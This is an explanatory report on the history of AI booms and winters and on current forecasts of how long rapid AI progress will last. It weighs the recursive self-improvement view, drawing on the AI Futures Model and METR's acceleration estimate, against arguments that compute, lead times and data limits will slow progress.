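# How long rapid AI progress will last, and what that means for policy

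## What an AI boom is and how its length is forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that people do by thinking, such as translating a text or finding a fault in an engine. Its history since 1956 has included AI booms, which are periods when the abilities of AI systems, or the money and interest around them, grew much faster than their long-run rate. When results fell short of expectations, funders withdrew, and researchers call the lean years that followed an AI winter. The present boom began in 2012 and grew much larger after 2022. Forecasters disagree on whether it will last many more years, is close to a slowdown or is about to accelerate. Governments, companies and charitable funders have to plan without knowing which forecast is right.

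Forecasters disagree partly because they use the word "boom" for three things. A technical expansion is growth in what AI systems can do. An investment expansion is growth in the money that governments and companies put into research, chips, buildings and start-ups. An adoption expansion is growth in the use of AI by people and organizations. Each encourages the others, since better systems attract money and paying users justify more investment, but one can stop while another continues. Investors in internet companies lost heavily after 2000 while the number of internet users kept growing. A prediction that "the boom ends in 2028" is therefore unclear unless the forecaster says which expansion will end.

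### Two earlier booms

AI's founders met at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 on a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. The US Defense Department provided larger sums. Its research agency (ARPA, later DARPA) turned a collection of small projects into a large field after 1962, according to *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, the National Academies' history of federal support. ARPA gave a few laboratories money with few conditions; Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for instance, spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI. Expectations far exceeded results. Herbert Simon, one of the founders, predicted in 1960 that machines would be technically able to do every human job in an organization in much less than 25 years, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM.

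Machine translation was the first branch to lose its backing. Three US agencies that wanted Russian documents in English asked a committee of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), for advice. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put government spending on machine translation at about $20 million over ten years. The Air Force's system, whose output people had to correct, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while contract translators charged $33, and there were more translators than jobs for them. The committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation soon, and US agencies largely stopped funding the research for about twenty years. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), however, US research on translation had probably received closer to $12–13 million, some projects had lost their funding before the committee reported, and others continued until the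 1970s.

In Britain the downturn came in 1973. The Science Research Council had commissioned a survey of AI from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, and published it with researchers' replies as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). Lighthill accepted work on practical automation and on computer models of the brain, but saw little reason to fund the robot-building that researchers presented as a bridge between them. He said the general cause of past disappointments was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine facts grows far faster than the number of facts. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, and twenty have more than two quintillion, so a program that could search a toy world of colored blocks could not search the real world. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a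 decade.

The American side is less clear. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. The National Academies found that DARPA's payments to the leading laboratories still hardly fell, though the agency asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) follows the usual account and dates a first AI winter from the mid-1970s to 1980. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that this winter did not happen, because the main US association of AI specialists grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership does not measure grant funding, so the two accounts may both be right, with money becoming scarcer in Britain, in machine translation and at some famous laboratories while the field as a whole grew.

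The second AI winter, which nobody disputes, followed a 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that apply a few hundred if-then rules that engineers draw out of specialists in interviews. The showpiece was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into manufacturing plans. XCON started with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Senator cites estimates that commercial investment reached about $1 billion in 1985. Governments also invested, partly because they feared Japan's Fifth Generation computing project. In 1983, DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years to a Strategic Computing Program, and total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

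Several things then went wrong at about the same time. Expert systems gave unreliable answers in cases their rules barely covered, and the rules needed constant upkeep. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, which few other companies could afford. General-purpose workstations overtook the expensive machines that start-ups had designed for Lisp, the programming language of most AI research. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on the self-driving army vehicle that was meant to prove its program's worth. Drew McDermott of Yale had described almost exactly this sequence in 1984, under the name "AI Winter", as an unlikely worst case. By Haigh's count, the field took two decades to recover its standing.

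Use of the technology spread anyway. The number of AI-related patents the US issued each year rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, according to the National Academies, though new rules on patenting algorithms account for part of the rise. Database companies added rule engines to their products. In 1997, Dragon Systems released a dictation program whose methods traced back to a speech project that DARPA had declined to extend in the 1970s. The collapse of AI around 1988 shows up in venture capital but not in patents, which kept growing throughout.

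### The expansion since 2012

The current boom uses a different technique, the neural network. A neural network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure changes step by step until the program's output fits a large set of examples. In 2012 a neural network beat all rival methods at recognizing objects in photographs. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind large language models, which learn to predict text and can then answer questions or write software.

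The change of scale came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At a leading AI conference, Senator counted one paper with large language models in its title in 2022 and 264 in 2025. Citing Stanford's AI Index, he reports that corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024. Adjusted for inflation, that is over eighty times the 1985 figure, though the two figures do not cover quite the same things. In 2024, 78% of organizations used AI for at least one function. But an MIT project found that 95% of companies' generative AI pilot projects were failing, so AI can be widely adopted and still bring most users little benefit.

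Senator sees three ways for such a boom to end. The technology can fall short of expectations and lose its funding, as expert systems did. Expectations can gradually fall to match what the technology does well. Or the technology can meet expectations and transform the world, as the internet eventually did.

### What drives progress

Developers make better models with more compute, better algorithms and more data. Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run a model, measured in calculations, chips or dollars. More compute lets a developer train a larger network on more examples. Better algorithms get more out of each calculation. Data supply the examples, which at first were mostly text from the internet. Developers need money for all three, to pay for chips, electricity, researchers and data licenses. Technical progress therefore depends on investment much more than it did in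 the 1980s, when a system of a few hundred rules could run on a single workstation.

Forecasters often combine compute and algorithms in one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose that a developer uses 4 times as much compute as a year ago, and that algorithmic efficiency has tripled, so that a given result now takes a third of the calculations. Effective compute has then grown

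4 × 3 = 12 times.

A second year at the same rate brings the total to 144. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at their current pace, the yearly factor would fall from 12 to 3. It might fall further, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Forecasts of the technical expansion disagree about several main points, including how far AI could make up for missing compute by doing more of the research itself.

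### Two ways to measure capability

Effective compute measures what goes into a model. Forecasters rely on two other scales, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, to measure the model's capabilities.

The time horizon comes from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains the procedure. Skilled contractors first do the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then tries each task six times. Finally METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which one can write as

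p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β is the steepness of the curve. A model's 80% horizon can be much shorter than its 50% horizon. With β = 1, it is a quarter as long.

*Doubling time* is the time a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave OpenAI's model o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year. Later estimates of the rate are higher.

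A two-hour time horizon does not mean that a model works for two hours or that it can do every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The contractors also started each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would, so an employee who knows it would often need less time. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

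The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by the research group Epoch AI, gets around the ceiling of any single test by combining scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using models tested on several benchmarks to link easy tests with hard ones. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, a score of 150.

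Those 20 points have no natural unit, so they do not mean 15% more ability and cannot be converted directly into hours of work. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, while time horizons have multiplied. Both can be true because equal steps on the ECI may correspond to ever larger steps in task length. The shape of a curve on one scale is therefore weak evidence that progress in general is speeding up or slowing down.

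### A forecast is a distribution

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. The level matters as much as the date, since AI that can replace a company's programmers may come decades before AI that doubles economic growth. Nobody can know the date, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. The table shows an invented forecast from the end of 2026.

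| Year of the event | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 18% | 30% |
| 2029 | 13% | 43% |
| 2030 | 9% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 72% |
| 2036–2045 | 12% | 84% |
| 2046–2060 | 10% | 94% |
| Later or never | 6% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028. The median, the year by which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2030. The 80% range, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to the mid-2050s. All three describe the same opinion. The headline "Expert expects the event in 2028" would be accurate about the mode, but this expert gives an 82% chance that the event won't happen that year. Forecasts of this kind usually have a long late tail because an event can come only a little sooner than expected but much later.

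*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, shows how easily these numbers get mixed up. It described an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI improves AI, in 2027. One co-author explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year (his mode), but that his median had already moved to 2028 and his co-authors' medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. When the group later revised its forecasts, several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with a new median. The group corrected them in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

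There are four competing views of the present AI boom. Some forecasters expect AI to take over much of AI research within years, which would accelerate technical progress. Others expect progress to slow once companies can no longer multiply their compute every year. A third group expects AI to change society over decades, because people and institutions adapt slowly however good the models become. The fourth view is that the boom will last as long as investors believe that revenue will cover the cost of chips and data centers, so it could end while the models are still improving. Only the first two views directly contradict each other. Slow adoption or a fall in investment could accompany either, at least for some years.

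## The view that AI will speed up its own development

Some forecasters expect AI progress to accelerate because AI can do AI research. Researchers write code, run experiments, read the results and decide what to try next, almost entirely on computers. If AI does more of this work, better models will arrive sooner, and those models can do even more of it. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement.

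Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a broad case for taking the idea seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Based on what they call preliminary evidence, they conclude that an intelligence explosion could squeeze years of advances into months or less.

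### How the loop works

A leading AI company employs a few thousand researchers. Each new model can take over more of their tasks and do them faster, so the company's effective workforce grows even if it hires nobody. Chan and colleagues estimate that once models match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's models, one company's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers.

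This workforce looks for better algorithms, which make the next model more capable and let each copy of the model run on fewer calculations, so the same chips can run more copies. At the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Better chips would help too, but chip factories and data centers take years to build, while a company can use a better algorithm almost at once. The argument therefore centers on a software-only singularity, which is self-reinforcing progress from better algorithms alone.

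How much AI speeds up research depends heavily on the tasks that people still do. If AI did 80% of research work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would go five times as fast, and making AI better at its 80% would not speed it up further. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

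Those who expect AI to master the remaining tasks quickly often point to mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI research rewards persistence as mathematics does, and that AI will make similar progress in it. The comparison is weaker where results are slow or expensive to check, such as when researchers must train a large model to test an idea.

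### When the loop sustains itself

A feedback loop in AI research speeds up progress only if each improvement adds enough research labor to outweigh the extra difficulty of finding the next one. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Better computers have long helped engineers design better computers, yet progress in chips stayed fairly steady.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, state the condition with a standard equation from the economics of growth. In simplified form it is

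dA/dt = θ · A^φ · R^λ.

A is the quality of the algorithms, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers can duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement is harder to find than the last.

Now suppose that AI has fully replaced human researchers, the number of chips is fixed, and a shortage of experiments does not limit research. Research effort then grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Replacing R with A gives a growth rate of A proportional to A^(φ+λ−1), so progress speeds up if φ + λ is greater than 1. Forecasters usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research effort.

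With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, r is 1.4, and each doubling of A takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months, an unlimited number of doublings would take less than four years under the equation, which is why people speak of a singularity. Physical limits would stop real progress well before that. With λ = 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so growth slows instead of exploding.

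Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance at ten times today's pace about 18 months after full automation. But the estimates rest on limited historical data, and 1.2 is not far above the threshold.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built the most detailed public model of how this might unfold. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates one leading company and gives the dates at which it passes several milestones:

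- **Automated Coder (AC):** the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** AI is ahead of the best humans by twice the distance between the best humans and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

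In the model, research depends on three inputs. Coding ability determines how fast a company can set up experiments. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Experiment compute limits how many the company can run. As AI takes over coding, experiments become quick to write but still need chips, so further gains in coding help less and less. From then on, research taste matters most, because it raises the value of each experiment. In August 2026 Eli Lifland, a co-author of the model, estimated that a top researcher's experiments are about four times as valuable as a median researcher's.

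A taste-only singularity occurs if better research taste alone, without more compute or better coding, makes each doubling of AI's research speedup take less time than the last. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before in the median case, but doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. Results range from reaching superintelligence a few months after SAR to an intelligence explosion that stalls until the company gets more compute.

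The model also needs a starting point, the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The first estimate came from guessing how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to complete and extending the trend in METR's time horizons to that length. The result depends heavily on the shape of the trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, expects each doubling of the time horizon to come more easily than the last. When he assumed steady doubling instead, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034.

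Partly for this reason, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other starting points in August. The one they prefer is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The added part must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

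log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months,

and gives a date of May 2028. The full model also allows the doubling time to shrink as AI takes over more coding tasks.

The other new starting point is revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and extending that relationship gives an estimate of the revenue of a company that had just built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips the company uses to serve customers.

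All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the settings for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his numbers for it.

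### How the forecasts moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. The choice of year came mainly from judgment. Eli Lifland said in an interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the timing matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo thought that models were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly had to train them for those. The group finished its numerical timeline forecasts later, mostly to explain its reasoning, and moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting.

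According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI at the level of top experts was about 2070 in 2018 and had already moved to 2027 by the end of 2022. The table shows how his and Lifland's medians have changed since *AI 2027*. Only rows with the same milestone are comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
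| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The move to later dates during 2025 came more from changes to the model than from new evidence. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, and the new one gave December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can replace the coders. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of software research, and a bug had exaggerated the speedup. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added about a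 year. Counting experiment compute for the first time added another year, and new estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow, added the last.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the forecast dates about 18 months earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, giving four reasons. They had switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks, and they had added results for new models. They had also shortened their estimate of how long time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. The fourth reason was a judgment about what the measurements mean. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

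The August update moved the medians less. It added a simulation of the training that a company must do before it benefits from a better algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. It also clarified that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The forecasts remained very uncertain. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

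### The forecast of November 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) made a much larger change. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They stress that this is a bigger effect than making researchers 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on compute, and more productive researchers do not create more compute.

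All the authors now think SAR will likely arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the authors call for one. They cite METR's study as their biggest single source of evidence, but they also estimated the date of SAR in six ways.

| Method | Date for SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Further automation brings no extra speed |
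| Extend the labor uplift that staff report | mid-2028 | Staff judge their own productivity correctly |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 | The company's trend continues |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | For July, the whole speedup came in the past year; for December, staff reports are accurate |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 | A software-only singularity happens |
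| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | AI made progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 |

The February date is the earliest because, in a typical retained run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Adding the requirement that runs show an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later.

These methods overlap so much that their agreement adds little evidence. The straight-line method for research taste is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and two of the other methods use staff reports. METR's estimate and the automation figures both describe Anthropic. If much of Anthropic's recent progress had a temporary cause, most of the dates would be too early. Outsiders also cannot check METR's 80% because, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic removed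 most of the reasoning behind it from the public version.

Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Model had put the probability of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the set. Either the model was wrong or METR's estimate is too high, and possibly both. The model's developers looked for mistakes in it and reached no firm conclusion. So the February 2027 date comes from a small, unusual set of runs of a model that its developers think went wrong somewhere.

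METR's estimate could also be too high, since its range runs from 1.3 to 3. If Anthropic's progress were 1.3 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the gain, AI's own contribution would be a factor of about 1.24. That would fit the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI. Mowshowitz agrees that the dates should move earlier, but by less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and he thinks that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline.

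### Could compute and slow experiments stop the loop?

The main objection is that ideas need testing. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that the outcome depends on how easily research labor can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more or better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and the condition φ + λ > 1 applies. If σ is below 1, the supply of compute caps research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires φ > 1, meaning progress makes further progress easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

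Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58 and favors an explosion. But the leading models grew over the same years, and an experiment may be informative only if it is nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve. When they counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments. Both results rest on 27 observations, and for lack of data they assumed that every company, in every year, divided its compute between research and training as OpenAI did in 2024.

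The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that AI might find ways to extrapolate better, but they consider the question open. Training time is a separate limit, since a large run can take three months or more and extra researchers do not make the chips faster. A company can partly get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting a new one, though nobody knows how far that can go.

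Some critics think the loop is much too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam calculated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. He argued in part that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's study has since weakened that argument, at least for Anthropic. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarizes, estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because φ can be below 1 while φ + λ is above 1.

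The AI Futures Project replies that its model already accounts for limited experiment compute, which slows the loop but does not necessarily stop it. A researcher with better taste learns more from the same number of experiments. Lifland adds that a company with almost unlimited AI labor could turn to research that needs less compute, and that AI could also help design and build chips, which might make a substantial difference within a year. With these points in mind, in December 2025 he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within one year, and 60% within three. In August 2026, his co-author Brendan Halstead gave a 25% chance that delays the model leaves out would stretch the step from Automated Coder to TED-AI to at least six months.

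This reply depends on how quickly AI's research taste improves, which is one of the hardest numbers in the model to measure. In 2025 the authors estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. In August 2026 Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts on tasks with checkable answers, which suggests faster improvement. If taste improves too slowly for a software-only singularity, AI could still reach superintelligence in the model, but only as fast as companies can add compute.

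## The view that progress will slow when computing power grows more slowly

Forecasters who expect a slowdown point out that companies have improved their models by multiplying compute, spending and staff year after year, and that none of these can keep multiplying for long. A company that doubled its annual spending every year from $15 billion would, after 14 years, be spending more than the whole world now produces in a year.

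Some of the recent growth also came from changes that can happen only once. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, used to devote most of its advanced capacity to mobile phones. AI's share has since risen to about half, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026. That share can double only once more, after which AI chip production can grow only as fast as TSMC adds factories. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and two more tenfold increases would take it to 300,000.

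Many forecasters who expect AI progress to accelerate accept that growth in computing power will slow. The AI Futures Project, for instance, projects a gradual slowdown. Forecasters disagree about whether AI will take over AI research before that happens, and about how closely progress follows computing power.

### Larger projects take longer

In September 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that the growth of compute will slow because lead times get longer as AI companies grow. A project's lead time is the time between deciding to start it and putting it to use.

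The argument for this view begins with investors' caution, because nobody knows how much a much larger stock of chips would earn. Hardware for the second phase of Colossus, a data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, cost nearly $10 billion, so a thousand times as much would cost at least $10 trillion. Investors who spent that at once would lose an enormous sum if they had overestimated the returns. Growing in stages, say tenfold each time, is safer because investors can see what each stage earns before paying for the next. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

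A company can wait for results before adding computing power and lose little time, as long as it can rent the chips. The delay grows once it needs buildings, power plants and factories that do not exist yet.

| What the next stage requires | Value of the company's compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
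| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investment grows 10,000-fold from the first row to the last, and the lead time grows by four to five years, so each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year.

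The total delay is harder to follow, because Edelman and Ho write that the delays accumulate but do not show the sum. They put OpenAI's compute at more than $15 billion in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion after 5.3 years, around 2030, but they expect longer lead times to postpone this to around 2035. Yet the increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 67-fold, or 1.8 tenfold steps, which should lengthen the lead time by only 1.8 years.

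One reconstruction comes close to their figure. Suppose that OpenAI expands 2.2-fold at a time, which used to take a year, and always waits for the results before it starts the next expansion. Each step then takes a year plus all the lead time added since 2025. That addition rises from zero to 1.8 years, so it averages 0.91 years over 5.33 steps:

5.33 × 0.91 ≈ 4.9 years.

The estimated delay depends heavily on how much waiting is assumed. With tenfold stages, there are only 1.8 steps, and the same calculation gives a delay of 1.7 years. A company that orders its next data center while it is still building the last one would also lose about two years at most. Five years is therefore a high estimate, because it assumes that investors stop and check after every doubling or so.

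Edelman and Ho are more confident that progress will slow than about how much it will slow. They think each tenfold step might add only four months, which would cut the reconstructed delay to 1.6 years. Builders can also sometimes go much faster than usual. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while such a project normally takes one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and better benchmarks might help investors predict a model's earnings before it is deployed. Slower growth in total compute would also take time to affect the models. A company can respond by giving a larger share of its compute to training, which Edelman and Ho think could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

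### Money and text

The AI commentator Vladimir Nesov argued in 2025 that a slowdown would come after about 2028, based on the cost of a single training system. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026 and about 160 times the computing power, or growth of 3.55-fold a year. Most of this growth came from higher spending. A leading system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and $22–28 billion in 2026, while computing power per dollar rose only about 1.4-fold a year.

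If spending kept growing at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the first sum barely possible and the second out of reach, unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending levels off, only the 1.4-fold improvement remains. Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold would take

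log(2,000) / log(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years,

or until about 2050. Nesov later moved this to about 2045, because the largest companies would probably go on raising their spending a little.

Revenue has grown fast enough since then to weaken the argument about money. 80,000 Hours puts the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $100 billion a year in September 2026, after more than tripling annually for over four years. On that trend it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, and the companies could afford a $770 billion system. But chip production could still limit growth. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, might be able to support only 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would then grow about 1.5-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure though for a different reason. As of October 2026,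 total AI compute was still growing about threefold a year.

Nesov also expected companies to run out of text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to a well-known 2022 result, training works best with about 20 tokens per parameter, or adjustable number, in the network. Many newer models use only a small part of their network for each token, which saves compute but raises the best ratio. For a model that uses about 3% of its network at a time, Nesov estimated 240 tokens per active parameter. A model trained on the Abilene system would then need about 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before filtering, and the largest disclosed training sets held about 40 trillion. Developers can use the same text about five times with little loss, which would stretch those 40 trillion tokens to 200 trillion. A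 model trained on a 2028 system with 12 times the compute would need 1,400 trillion.

Later developments have weakened this part of the argument. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes successful reasoning more likely. The correct solutions can also be used to train the next model, so 80,000 Hours thinks the method largely solves the shortage of data. Nesov had doubted that it would, because reinforcement learning might only make a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. In one experiment he cited, models trained this way did better on a single try, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 tries. Better reliability alone can hardly explain the results since then. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached the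 ceiling of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, little more than a year after that tier was released.

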